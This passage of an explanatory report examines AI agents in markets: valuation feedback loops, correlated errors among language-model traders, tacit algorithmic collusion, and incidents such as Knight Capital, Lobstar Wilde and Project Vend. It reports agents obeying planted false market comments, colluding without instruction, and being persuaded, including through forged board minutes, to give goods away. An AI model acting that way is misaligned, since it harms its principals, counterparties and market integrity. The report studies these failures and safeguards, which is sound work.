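| 0% | 0.15 | 2 | $11,800 |
| 5% | 0.19 | 2 | $12,300 |
| 50% | 0.53 | 4 | $21,100 |
| 100% | 0.90 | 22 | $100,000 |

iBuyers made about 5% of purchases in their main markets in 2018, where the loop is hardly stronger than it is with no agents at all. The evidence from Zillow's estimates is therefore reassuring about markets like those of the past decade, but says little about one where agents make half the purchases. Errors in such a market should still fade, though more slowly. They would grow only if agents regularly paid more than their estimates, or if the model projected recent price rises into the future.

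Agents can also add a new error in every cycle through the winner's curse. Arbuzov, Bei and Shvets (2026), in *Estimated Dynamic Equilibrium Model*, studied what happens when winning bids become the basis for later valuations. If *n* buyers bid their own estimates, with errors spread evenly between −σ and +σ, then:

expected winning bid = value × [1 + σ(*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1)]

With three bidders and errors of up to 10%, the winning bid is 5% too high on average. If each cycle adds 5%, prices settle 10% too high with a loop gain of 0.5 and 50% too high with a gain of 0.9, but they keep rising with a gain of one.

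Arbuzov and colleagues' model has a gain of one because bidders start from the home's latest market value and have no other evidence of its worth. In simulations with errors of up to 15%, home values rose by an average of 4.3% per round. The average rise was 1.0% when rising prices attracted sellers and drove away buyers. Arbuzov and colleagues suggest that valuation models trained on sale prices inherit this upward bias, but they tested this only in simulated markets. Agents would weaken this bias if they lowered their bids to allow for the winner's curse.

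Silaghi, Alssadi and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling the Feedback of AI Price Estimations on Actual Market Values*, criticise Fu and colleagues for assuming that overestimates and underestimates cancel out. In their model of a persistent seller's market, no home sells below its published estimate. If the estimate is too high, the owner gets the inflated price, but if it is too low, better-informed bidders pay the true value, and the algorithm wrongly treats this as a rise in the value of the whole location. If estimates are equally likely to be $20,000 too high or too low, sale prices end up $10,000 too high on average, and these prices feed into the next estimates.

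Such a strict floor does not fit the evidence on human buyers and sellers. It would make sale prices follow the estimate about half the time, so *w* would be around 50% instead of 15%. But if many owners told their agents never to accept less than the published estimate, Silaghi and colleagues' assumption would become much more realistic.

### Why a contaminated model can look accurate

Valuation companies test their models by comparing estimates with later sale prices. If the estimate influences the sale price, this test understates the error. Rearranging Malik and Manzoor's mixture gives:

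estimate − sale price = (1 − *w*) × (estimate − true value)

If an estimate is $20,000 too high, the measured error is $17,000 when *w* is 15% and $2,000 when *w* is 90%. When *w* is 100%, the measured error is zero, however wrong the estimate was.

Malik and Manzoor show that this can become a second feedback loop. As the estimates' measured accuracy improves, people rely on them more, which improves their measured accuracy further. In the extreme case, every home sells for exactly its estimate, and the estimates are no longer connected to what buyers would otherwise have paid. Malik and Manzoor's analysis doesn't predict a bubble, because mistakes on individual homes fade and are unrelated across homes. It also assumes that nobody corrects for the effect of the estimates on prices.

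People have good reason to rely on these estimates. A later study by Fu and others found that the Zestimate reduces uncertainty and benefits both buyers and sellers, especially in low-income neighbourhoods, according to INFORMS's *New Research Finds Zillow’s Zestimate Reduces Uncertainty and Improves Outcomes* (2025).

Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov (2024), in *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect in Machine Learning*, describe the problem more generally. One of their examples is a house-price model that learns from purchases it recommended. They proved that such a system's measured errors shrink towards zero under some conditions and grow without limit under others, and their experiments on synthetic data supported these results. Errors can therefore fall because of feedback, even when the model has not improved.

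This weakens one of a trading agent's main safeguards, comparing its estimates with resale prices. If it resells a house to another agent that uses a similar model, the price will seem to confirm the original estimate. An overestimate may go unnoticed until a buyer who relies on other evidence, such as a family that wants to live there, refuses to pay that much.

### Measuring the loop

An agent's developers can't discover the loop gain by testing it on older data. Schmitt (2026), in *Algometrics*, proved this for a simple case in which:

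next price change = what would have happened anyway + β × the agent's trade + noise

Before the agent started trading, its trades were all zero, so data from that period fits every possible value of β equally well, however much there is.

Schmitt also showed that the model that is most accurate on old data can be less accurate than another when used for trading. Suppose a share would rise by $10 if nobody traded on forecasts, and trading on a forecast removes 70% of the predicted rise because the purchases push the price up early. If a model predicts a $10 rise, the share then rises by only $3, so the forecast is off by $7. If a model predicts $2.50, the share rises by $8.25, and the forecast is off by $5.75.

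Randomizing some trades can reveal β. For example, an agent could skip a random tenth of the houses it would have bought and later compare prices near the skipped houses with prices near the purchased ones. Its developers could also remove its purchases from the model's training data. Purchases by other companies' agents would remain, although developers can sometimes identify those from deed records.

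*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) gives a shortcut for predicting where a model's estimates will settle when it is repeatedly retrained on data it has influenced. Suppose its estimate for a house goes from $300,000 to $312,000 and then to $318,000. The second change is half the first, so the loop gain is 0.5 and the estimate should settle at $324,000. This works only if nothing else changes between updates. House prices also move for other reasons, and Hardt shows that the calculation can then give the wrong gain.

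Hardt also proves that developers can stabilise a loop with a gain above one by penalising large estimates during training. A penalty of strength δ divides the gain by 1 + δ, so a penalty of 0.5 cuts a gain of 1.2 to 0.8. The estimates then settle in the right proportions to one another, but not necessarily at the right level. That may be enough for a website that ranks videos by quality, but an agent that compares its estimate with a listed price in dollars also needs the level to be right.

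## Do many agents trading on the same gap make prices more accurate?

If one agent estimates that a share is underpriced, others running similar software probably will too. Their purchases push the price towards their estimate of the share's value and shrink the remaining profit. This makes the price more accurate only if the estimate is right and the agents compete.

### How competition closes a gap

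Suppose a share trades at $100 and several agents estimate, correctly, that it is worth $120. Each share they buy raises the price by 1 cent, and they all pay the final price. An agent on its own would buy 1,000 shares and stop at $110, because a larger order would raise the price of every share in it. An agent with rivals has less reason to hold back, because its rivals also benefit from the lower price. If *n* agents each place the most profitable order given the others' orders, together they close *n*/(*n* + 1) of the gap. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) use this as the competitive benchmark for judging how trading algorithms behave in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*.

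| Agents | Shares each buys | Final price | Combined profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | $110.00 | $10,000 |
| 2 | 667 | $113.33 | $8,889 |
| 9 | 200 | $118.00 | $3,600 |
| 99 | 20 | $119.80 | $396 |

Competition reduced the profits on Polymarket's riskless trades in the same way, but those trades required no estimate, and most gaps depend on one. If the share is really worth $100 and all 99 agents overvalue it by $20, the same competition pushes the price up to $119.80.

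When the agents' estimates differ, the price approaches their average, so it can be accurate even if the individual estimates are not. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), a survey of research on how trading works, points out that this kind of argument depends on the errors being independent. Agents that run the same model, or learned from similar data, may all be wrong in the same direction.

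### Errors that agents share

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, measured how similarly language models trade. They split each agent's order into two parts:

order = λ × (value − price) + everything else

The first part is corrective, because it pushes the price towards value. The parameter λ measures how strongly the agent responds to the gap. With a λ of 1.5, an agent facing a $20 gap buys 30 shares, plus or minus the second part, which reflects the agent's reactions to recent price trends, news, or how much cash it has left. These reactions can be sensible, but they move the price for reasons other than the current gap.

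Write σ² for the variance of the second part for one agent, and ρ for the average correlation between agents. For *N* agents:

variance of the average = (1 − ρ)σ²/*N* + ρσ²

As with averages of house sales, adding more agents shrinks only the first term.

To estimate ρ, Ross and colleagues gave seven language models the same 64 trading scenarios, which varied the gap, the recent trend, the volatility and analysts' opinions. They averaged five answers from each model to each scenario, removed the part that the gap explained, and compared what remained across all 21 pairs of models. The variance for a single model was 0.021, and averaging more models could not reduce it below 0.010, which implies a correlation of about 0.48. Averaging ten such models would reduce the variance to about 0.011, and averaging a thousand would barely reduce it further. Even an unlimited number would reduce the variance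 only about as much as two independent models would.

More capable models also behaved more alike. Ross and colleagues measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, and with ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. For each pair of models, they used average capability and whether the same company made both to predict how alike the two behaved. This regression explained 58% of the variation in how alike the pairs behaved with MMLU-Pro and about 48% with Chatbot Arena ratings. Having the same maker had no significant effect. A principal who spreads money across agents from several AI companies may therefore get less diversification than expected.

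The link with capability is less certain than it looks from these figures. The 21 pairs come from only seven models, so one unusual model affects six of the pairs. Weaker models could also share just as many biases as stronger ones and look less alike only because their answers are more random, and averaging five answers removes only some of that randomness.

### Adding agents to a simulated market

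Agents that behave similarly make prices more accurate when they are right. Ross and colleagues simulated a market in a single share over 100 rounds. The share's true value started at $100, jumped to $120 in round 33 and fell to $90 in round 66. Some traders were copies of one language model, and the rest were noise traders, who bought and sold at random. The agents could see the price, their own cash and holdings, and a slightly noisy figure for the share's fair value.

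As agents replaced noise traders, the average distance between price and value fell steadily with all three models tested. The table shows the results, averaged over five runs, when every trader was an agent.

| Model | Response to the gap (λ) | Average pricing error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 1.51 | $1.33 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.25 | $1.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.15 | $2.10 |

Sonnet is the most capable of the three on general tests, but it left the largest error because it placed the smallest orders for a given gap.

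Larger orders are not always better, though. In this simulation, the price moves each round by the average order multiplied by a number δ, which is higher in a thinner market. If all the traders are agents and respond only to the gap, then:

next gap = (1 − δλ) × current gap

In each round, the agents' combined orders move the price by δλ times the gap. When δλ is 0.5, the gap halves every round. At 1.5, the agents overshoot, and a share that was $20 too cheap becomes $10 too expensive. Above 2, each overshoot is bigger than the last. Agents with perfect estimates can therefore make a thin market unstable if they all respond at once without allowing for one another's orders.

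The experiment shows that these models trade sensibly when they are given a good estimate, but not that they can produce one. For an agent buying houses or second-hand goods, producing the estimate is the hard part, and a shared error at that step would do the most damage.

### When every agent reads the same false story

In another experiment, Ross and colleagues added eight market comments to what every agent read in every round. In one version, the comments were generic and conflicting. In the other, all eight claimed that the displayed fair value was 25% to 30% too high and told the agents to trade on a lower figure. The researchers ran each condition three times.

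With the generic comments, all of the agents' orders pushed the price towards its true value. With the false ones, the share of orders in the right direction fell to 68% for Gemini, 54% for Haiku and 42% for Sonnet, and the pricing error grew as agents joined. When all the traders were agents, the error reached five to seven times that in a market of only noise traders.

This experiment is close to a worst case. Real news is rarely unanimous and doesn't usually come with instructions, so the experiment partly measures how readily the models obey planted text. The simulated market also had no traders with other evidence. Suppose a share is worth $120, but half the traders believe it is worth $90 and the other half know its true value. If both groups respond equally strongly to the gap they see, the price settles at $105. Without the second group, it settles at $90. Noise traders can't replace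 that group, because their orders don't tend to push the price back up. In a real market, the better-informed traders would also need enough money to hold their positions until other traders stopped believing the story.

Three runs per condition are too few to rank the models reliably. All the agents in a run were copies of one model, which makes their errors more alike than they would be in a market with different models. The market also had only one asset, so an agent that distrusted its price could not invest in another.

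Other experiments have found less agreement among language models. Researchers at the European Central Bank compared them with simpler learning algorithms in a simulation where investors could withdraw their money. The simpler algorithms coordinated closely but were prone to extreme behaviour resembling a bank run. The language models were less prone to runs, but their behaviour was varied and hard to predict. The two results are compatible because the decision to withdraw depends on what an investor expects others to do, and models can disagree about that even if they interpret the same market news in the same way.

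### Leaving a gap open on purpose

Agents with accurate estimates can still leave the price wrong if each gains by trading less. This can happen with the two agents from the first example, who compete for the share worth $120.

| Orders | Final price | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both compete, with 667 shares each | $113.33 | $4,444 each |
| Both hold back, with 500 shares each | $110.00 | $5,000 each |
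| One holds back at 500, the other buys 750 | $112.50 | $3,750 and $5,625 |

Two agents trading on the same gap earn more if both limit their trades, but each could earn still more by trading heavily while the other holds back. People usually have to communicate and threaten to punish cheating to sustain such an arrangement. Dou and colleagues found that trading algorithms can sustain it without communicating.

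Their simulated market offers a new asset in each round. Two algorithms know its value in advance, and everyone else learns it when the round ends. The algorithms trade against noise traders and against investors who ignore short-term news, while a market maker sets the price. They learn by a method called Q-learning. Each keeps a table with a score for every combination of market conditions and order size, and after each round it updates one entry:

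new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit + γ × best score available next round)

Here α is the weight on the latest result and γ is the weight on the future. Dou and colleagues set α at 0.01 and γ at 0.95. Early on, the algorithms mostly choose their orders at random. Later they nearly always choose the order with the highest score.

When there was little random trading, the algorithms captured about 75% of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have made, and earned about 10% more than competing traders. In the share example, this would put the final price at about $111.67 instead of $113.33 and make the remaining pricing error 25% larger. Most of the money came from the investors who ignored the news.

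Dou and colleagues then tested what sustained the arrangement. They forced one algorithm to trade more aggressively for a single round, which raised its own profit and cut its rival's. In the next round both algorithms traded aggressively and earned less than usual, before they drifted back to smaller orders. A large enough price movement had triggered this punishment. When the algorithms could no longer use the previous round's price, the extra profit fell to zero. This is strong evidence that they were using the price to detect cheating, even though nobody had programmed them to.

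### Restraint through bad learning

With heavy random trading, the algorithms could not use the price to detect cheating, but they still held back from trading aggressively. This time, when Dou and colleagues forced one of them to trade aggressively, its rival did not respond.

The cause was a bias in how the algorithms learned. Large orders expose an agent more to the swings that noise traders cause. Suppose a large order would earn $10 on average and a small one $8, but bad luck lowers the agent's estimate for the large order to $5. The agent switches to small orders and rarely tries a large one again, so it rarely sees results that would correct the estimate. If good luck had raised the estimate to $15 instead, the agent would have kept placing large orders, and the results would soon have corrected it. Each algorithm therefore ends up trading too cautiously, and because its rivals do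 too, they all make more money than they would by competing.

Dou and colleagues call the punishment mechanism "artificial intelligence" and the learning bias "artificial stupidity". Both make prices less accurate, but they need different remedies. A regulator could prevent the punishments by limiting how much an algorithm remembers, but Dou and colleagues warn that this could worsen the learning bias.

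At a European Central Bank conference, Goldstein (2026) summarised a later study with the same co-authors. In it, algorithms that could plan ahead bought together to create a bubble, then sold together, and the price crashed. Agents like these would make prices less accurate by trading too much instead of too little.

### From shop prices to language models

Concern about this behaviour began with pricing by shops and manufacturers. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* credits Calvano and colleagues (2020) with showing that Q-learning algorithms that set prices for competing sellers learn to charge more than the competitive price. The algorithms kept prices high by punishing any seller that undercut the others, again without communicating.

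Language models can reduce competition without being trained from scratch to do so. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had language-model agents set prices in simulated markets with few sellers. The agents settled on prices above the competitive level without any instruction to collude, and seemingly harmless changes to the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which language models ran competing firms that sold several products. The firms had a memory of earlier rounds but no way to communicate, yet they divided the products between them. House-buying agents could similarly each keep to their own neighbourhoods, and owners would then receive fewer competing offers.

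In the experiments with language models, the agents ran firms that sold products, whereas Dou and colleagues' algorithms traded assets using private information. A firm that sets prices can see when a rival undercuts it, but a share trader has to infer what its rivals did from a price that many other people also influence.

### Would it happen in a real market?

The most common practical objection is that the algorithms take too long to learn. Dou and colleagues' simulations needed between 20 million and 50 billion rounds to settle. At one round per second during US trading hours, that is about 3.5 to 8,500 years. But firms can train their algorithms in simulated markets, as Dou and colleagues note hedge funds often do. A full experiment of 1,000 simulations took at most six hours on the computers Dou and colleagues used. Newer learning methods are also faster. *Interpreting and Countering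 Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023) cites work by Frick in which one of these methods reached prices above the competitive level after much less training than Q-learning needs.

This reply does not fully answer the objection. In the experiments, the algorithms learned by trading against each other. Real firms would each train an algorithm privately, in a simulator based on the firm's guess about its rivals. Algorithms that have learned to cooperate with their training partners may not cooperate with another firm's algorithm. The learning bias is more likely to persist when firms train separately, because an agent can learn to trade too cautiously without its rivals' cooperation.

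The market is also simplified, in that the algorithms know each asset's exact value and learn how a trade turned out as soon as the round ends. Dou and colleagues report that the results hold when the algorithms learn at different speeds and when the market maker is also a learning algorithm. They present the work as a proof of concept and call for models fitted to real market data. Goldstein argues that experiments on algorithms are easier to apply to real markets than experiments on people, though this depends on testing the kinds of algorithm that firms use. The results fit fast share trading much better than housing, where an agent waits months for a resale and would need almost as long to notice that a rival had started paying more.

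Competition is a stronger objection. When Dou and colleagues raised the number of algorithms from two to nine, the algorithms eventually captured a smaller fraction of the extra profit a cartel could make, and prices became more accurate. But profits stayed higher than they would be without collusion, and this fraction can understate the excess because a cartel has more to gain when there are more traders. In the share example, a perfect cartel raises profits by 12.5% with two agents and by 178% with nine, so a small fraction of the gain with nine could be larger than most of the gain with two.

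The simulations also exclude new agents. If two agents hold back and leave the share at $110, a third that knows what the share is worth can buy 500 shares, move the price to $115 and make $2,500. Agents are therefore most likely to keep holding back where few firms have the data or the speed to spot the gap.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion", which Brown counted 322 times in the Wharton paper, including variants. Brown asks how there can be a secret agreement when the researchers say there was no agreement, communication or intent. Dou and colleagues concede that the learning bias might not count as collusion under Calvano and colleagues' definition. The choice of word may matter a great deal in court, but it doesn't change how inaccurate the price is.

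All this evidence comes from simulations. Goldstein acknowledges that data limitations make it hard to study the question in real markets, where a researcher would need to know what information each algorithm had and what it traded.

### The Flash Crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. Ross and colleagues cite the event as a case of algorithms with similar rules acting together, and put the temporary loss at nearly $1 trillion. The report by two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, explains the event in more detail.

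Traders were already nervous that afternoon when a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers hold positions very briefly, bought some of the contracts and soon began selling them, largely to one another. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. In one 14-second period, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.

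The exchange then paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Buyers returned and its price began to recover, but many individual shares kept falling because the automated systems that normally offered to buy them had switched themselves off. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier, some at a penny a share.

The crash does not show that many agents made the same valuation error, because the program that started the selling did not value anything, and many of the systems that could have bought the underpriced shares had left the market. When a price suddenly falls by half, a trader's computer may be missing important news or receiving faulty data, so firms set their systems to stop until a person can check. Each firm's safeguard was reasonable on its own, but because so many firms had similar ones, buyers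 disappeared just as the gaps became largest.

Today's trading agents could repeat this even if their valuations were independent. If a thousand agents all have a hard limit that stops them from trading after a 10% fall, none of them will buy after an 11% fall. Varying the limits between agents would keep some of them in the market, though their principals would have to accept more risk.

### What regulators expect

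Recent official warnings about AI agents mostly concern possible future events rather than past ones like the Flash Crash. In a June 2026 speech, *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks, such as research. This is consistent with the European Central Bank's figure that algorithms based on machine learning account for 60% to 70% of share trading in the US and other major markets, because an algorithm can use machine learning to execute a strategy that a person chose.

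Breeden warned that this could change quickly, and that agents responding alike to the same prompts could amplify volatility when markets were under stress. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, had already asked for more work on AI agents in markets and payments, according to the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026). In November the committee warned that many agents at different institutions responding to similar information could worsen volatility and shortages of liquidity, Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reported. Jakubowski's *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026) reported that Jonathan Hall, a committee member, also named collusion as a risk.

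The Bank is also looking for evidence to replace some of this speculation. In April it told Parliament that it would test for herding that could deepen a sell-off, as Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) reported. In June it joined Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, in a project that simulates language models managing portfolios. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) announced the work. The researchers plan to compare the models with simple rule-based traders, look for what makes the models act alike, and test ways to change their behaviour.

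International bodies have similar concerns. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators across countries, began consulting in June on sound practices for adopting AI. Tobias Adrian of the International Monetary Fund said at the conference where Breeden spoke that agents trading with one another might promote collusion. He added that regulators might struggle to detect it because strategies can change quickly and are hard to interpret.

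Adrian (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and Financial Stability*, also raises the possibility that fast automated trading will spread from shares and currencies to assets that are harder to sell. Exchanges can halt trading, as one did for five seconds with the futures contract in 2010, but markets without a central exchange may have no way to do this. The lack of a halt matters little for houses, which sell slowly, but tokens on a blockchain can trade as fast as shares, and nobody can halt them.

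## How do agents lose money when nobody checks their transactions?

An agent can lose a lot of money even if its estimates of value are good and the market doesn't crash. Its order system may fail, it may lose track of what it owns, or someone may persuade or deceive it. The best-documented cases involve a stockbroker, a memecoin wallet and an office snack shop, with losses from about a thousand dollars to hundreds of millions.

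### Faulty execution

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US shares, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying its findings, traces the loss to old code on a single server.

The faulty program was a router, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to exchanges. It did not value anything. An old feature called Power Peg had a counter that stopped it once it had bought or sold the full amount. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code in place. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

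In late July 2012, Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that was about to start. The new code reused the flag that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician failed to install it on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter and kept sending orders to the exchanges.

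The router turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. In another 74, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own and would have to buy back.

Knight had several chances to prevent or reduce the loss. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before trading began at 9:30. Senior staff then saw a large position building up in an account with a limit of $2 million. The monitoring screen didn't display the limit, and no code stopped the orders when the account exceeded it. At the average rate that morning, Knight's unwanted positions would have passed $2 million in less than a second.

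The technology team tried to fix the router while it was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven working servers, which caused those servers to run Power Peg too. The SEC concluded that staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

Even an agent with perfect valuations would have lost money through this router. The missing safeguard was a simple check that compares the orders leaving the router with those entering it, which doesn't require an estimate of what any share is worth. If a customer has asked for 500 shares and the router has already bought 500, any further order for that request must be a mistake.

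### Lost and mistaken records

In February 2026, an agent called Lobstar Wilde gave away its entire holding of a memecoin, with a quoted value of at least $250,000. The agent's maker, the OpenAI employee Nik Pash, had given it a wallet containing $50,000 in cryptocurrency, an X account and the freedom to trade. Strangers then created a token in the agent's name and gave the agent 5% of the supply.

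An X user asked the agent for 4 SOL (about $320 in the Solana blockchain's currency) to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent sent about 52.4 million of its own tokens instead.

In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, Pash (writing as pashpashpash) attributes the mistake to a loss of memory. The agent's previous session had crashed because a tool's name exceeded a 200-character limit. The agent's software normally saves important facts before it shortens a long conversation, but a crash skips that step. In a new session, the agent read its old conversations and learned that it liked to buy tokens and give them to people who begged for money, but not that it already owned millions of tokens. It bought about $300 worth, checked its balance, and assumed the whole balance came from that purchase.

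According to ForkLog (2026), a user on X suggested instead that the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens, misread a raw number from another program, and sent 1,000 times as many. Finance Magnates' *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* reports this explanation as fact. The arithmetic is plausible. If 52,439 tokens were worth $320, 52.4 million were worth $320,000, which is within the range of published estimates.

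Pash's memory explanation is more likely than the other one. Pash and ForkLog both report that the agent sent everything it had, as it would have if Pash is right. Under the other explanation, the agent's balance would have had to be 1,000 times the intended gift by coincidence. Pash could also read the agent's logs. The size of the agent's last purchase before the transfer would help test the memory explanation further.

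If Pash is right, the agent read its balance correctly but lacked the balance from before the purchase, which it needed to subtract. It could also have noticed that $300 seemed to have bought about 1,000 times as many tokens as it should have at the market price. A hard limit of $1,000 per transfer would have stopped the gift under either explanation.

Poor records can also waste money slowly. In April 2026, Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents by having them run real businesses, opened a café in Stockholm run by an agent called Mona, built on Google's Gemini. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Mona ordered 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins for a café with a handful of staff. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs suggested that earlier orders had dropped out of the agent's context window, the amount of text a language model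 can consider at once.

Some odd orders had causes other than forgetting, so a complete list of past orders would not have prevented them. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs on an agent that bought 120 eggs for a café without a stove. The agent also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches because fresh tomatoes kept spoiling.

### What a thinly traded holding would fetch

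Estimates of what Lobstar Wilde gave away range from $250,000 to about $450,000, the figure Pash uses. Whale Alert's *AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde accidentally sent ~53M LOBSTAR* (2026) puts it at $441,788. Each figure is the number of tokens times the price of one token at some moment, and the price was changing quickly. ForkLog reports that the recipient sold the tokens for only about $40,000, because the sale pushed the price down.

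Many tokens trade against a pool that contains both tokens and cash. A program sets the price so that the number of tokens in the pool multiplied by the amount of cash stays constant. Suppose the pool starts with *x* tokens and *y* dollars, and someone sells it *q* tokens for *c* dollars. Then:

(*x* + *q*)(*y* − *c*) = *xy*

The quoted price before the sale is *y*/*x*, so the quoted value of the seller's tokens is *V* = *qy*/*x*. Solving for *c* gives:

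cash received = *V* / (1 + *V*/*y*)

If the tokens had a quoted value of $250,000 and sold for $40,000, the pool would have held about $48,000 in cash. The table shows what sales of different sizes would bring from such a pool, ignoring fees and assuming nobody else trades.

| Quoted value of tokens sold | Cash received | Fall in price |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $980 | 4% |
| $10,000 | $8,276 | 32% |
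| $50,000 | $24,490 | 76% |
| $250,000 | $40,268 | 97% |
| $1,000,000 | $45,802 | 99.8% |

The sale can't raise more than the $48,000 in the pool, however many tokens the seller has. The quoted price is accurate only for very small sales.

Unlike ForkLog, Whale Alert reports that the recipient got $40,000 by selling only some of the tokens. That would mean a deeper pool, but the remaining tokens would still be worth less than their quoted value. If the recipient sold half of a $250,000 holding for $40,000, the formula implies about $59,000 in the pool, and selling the other half immediately afterwards would have added only about $8,000.

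New buyers refilled the pool as publicity about the mistake pushed up the token's price. ForkLog later put the quoted value of the same tokens at $440,000. Trading in the token also earned fees for the agent. Pash reported that the agent's wallet, which had started with $50,000, held more than $300,000 by the end of the day. "A loss of $450,000" is therefore a poor description, since the agent had received the tokens free and its wallet ended up larger than it began.

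An agent that measures its wealth by multiplying price by quantity might report a large profit on a token it could never sell at that price, and then take bigger risks because it seems richer. It should value a thinly traded holding at what it would receive for selling all of it.

### Persuasion

An agent that talks to customers can lose money even if it has the right price in its records. In a 2025 experiment called Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs put Claude in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers on Slack.

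Anthropic reported that the first version of its shopkeeping agent, Claudius, used Claude Sonnet 3.7 and lost money. After an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others wanted metal cubes too. Claudius quoted prices without researching what the cubes cost and sold them at a loss, which caused the steepest fall in the shop's value. Customers also persuaded it to offer discount codes and to give away items, from crisps to a tungsten cube.

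Claudius did not reliably learn from these mistakes. One employee pointed out that a 25% discount for Anthropic staff made little sense when they were 99% of the customers. Claudius agreed and announced it would end the discount codes, but offered them again within days. It also missed good trades. When someone offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind.

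Customers' choices made the underpricing worse, because people who ask an agent for a quote buy when the price is too low and walk away when it is too high. iBuyers face the same adverse selection when they make offers to homeowners, but here the customer can also argue with the agent over the price.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which the company moved its agent, Claudius, to the newer Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, and improved its tools. Claudius could now always see what it had paid for each item, and its instructions required it to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared. Anthropic considers the required checks one of the most effective changes.

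Customers still found weaknesses. Some staff tried to buy gold bars below market value. Gold has a public price and is easy to resell, so anyone who succeeded would have made an almost risk-free profit at the shop's expense.

An engineer also asked Claudius to agree in advance on a price for onions in January. The proposed contract covered 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, or $260. If the market price rose, the shop would pay the customer the difference, and if it fell, the customer would pay the shop. Claudius and the AI agent that managed it were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a US law from 1958 bans onion futures. Neither agent had considered whether the contract was legal. The proposed terms also didn't limit what the shop might owe, which would have been $260 at a market price of $1.30 a pound and $780 at $2.60.

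The *Wall Street Journal* tested both versions in its newsroom in late 2025. Nearly 70 journalists got access to the first version, according to Joanna Stern's account, which To Vima republished. One sent more than 140 messages to persuade Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine, and it then announced a free-for-all. Another cited an invented company rule and told it to stop charging, so Claudius set every price to zero. It also approved buying a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, and was soon more than $1,000 in the red.

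Anthropic's staff and the journalists were trying to make the agent fail, so ordinary customers would probably have cost it less. But when an agent trades with strangers, people who enjoy or profit from pressuring it have a reason to seek it out once they learn that it gives in.

### A supervisor with the same blind spots

In the second phase, Anthropic added an agent called Seymour Cash to manage Claudius, partly to stop the free items and discounts. Discounts fell by about 80% and Claudius gave away half as many items, but Seymour Cash tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which also cost the shop money.

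When the shopkeeping agent Claudius asked its AI manager, Seymour Cash, for permission to treat a customer leniently, the manager approved about eight times as often as it refused. Anthropic doesn't report how many of these approvals were mistakes, and a generous refund is sometimes good for business. But it concluded that the shop may have become profitable despite the manager, which ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots.

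A simple calculation shows why sharing a model matters. Suppose an agent and its supervisor would each accept 20% of bad deals. If their mistakes have a correlation of *r*, the share of bad deals that both accept is:

0.2 × 0.2 + *r* × 0.2 × 0.8

If the agent and its supervisor make mistakes independently, 4% of bad deals get through. This rises to 12% if their mistakes have a correlation of 0.5, and to 20% if they always make the same mistakes, which is the same rate as with no supervisor.

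The newsroom trial gives more direct evidence of a shared weakness. The second version, with Seymour Cash in charge, initially rejected requests for lower prices. Then a journalist produced forged company papers, including minutes in which a board suspended the manager's authority and halted all profit-making sales. Claudius passed these on to Seymour Cash, which resisted at first but then accepted them, and everything became free again.

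Neither agent could independently check whether the board existed. A different model might have been more suspicious, but it would still have had to judge the papers by how convincing they looked. A supervisor could have checked them against a list of authorised people that customers could not edit.

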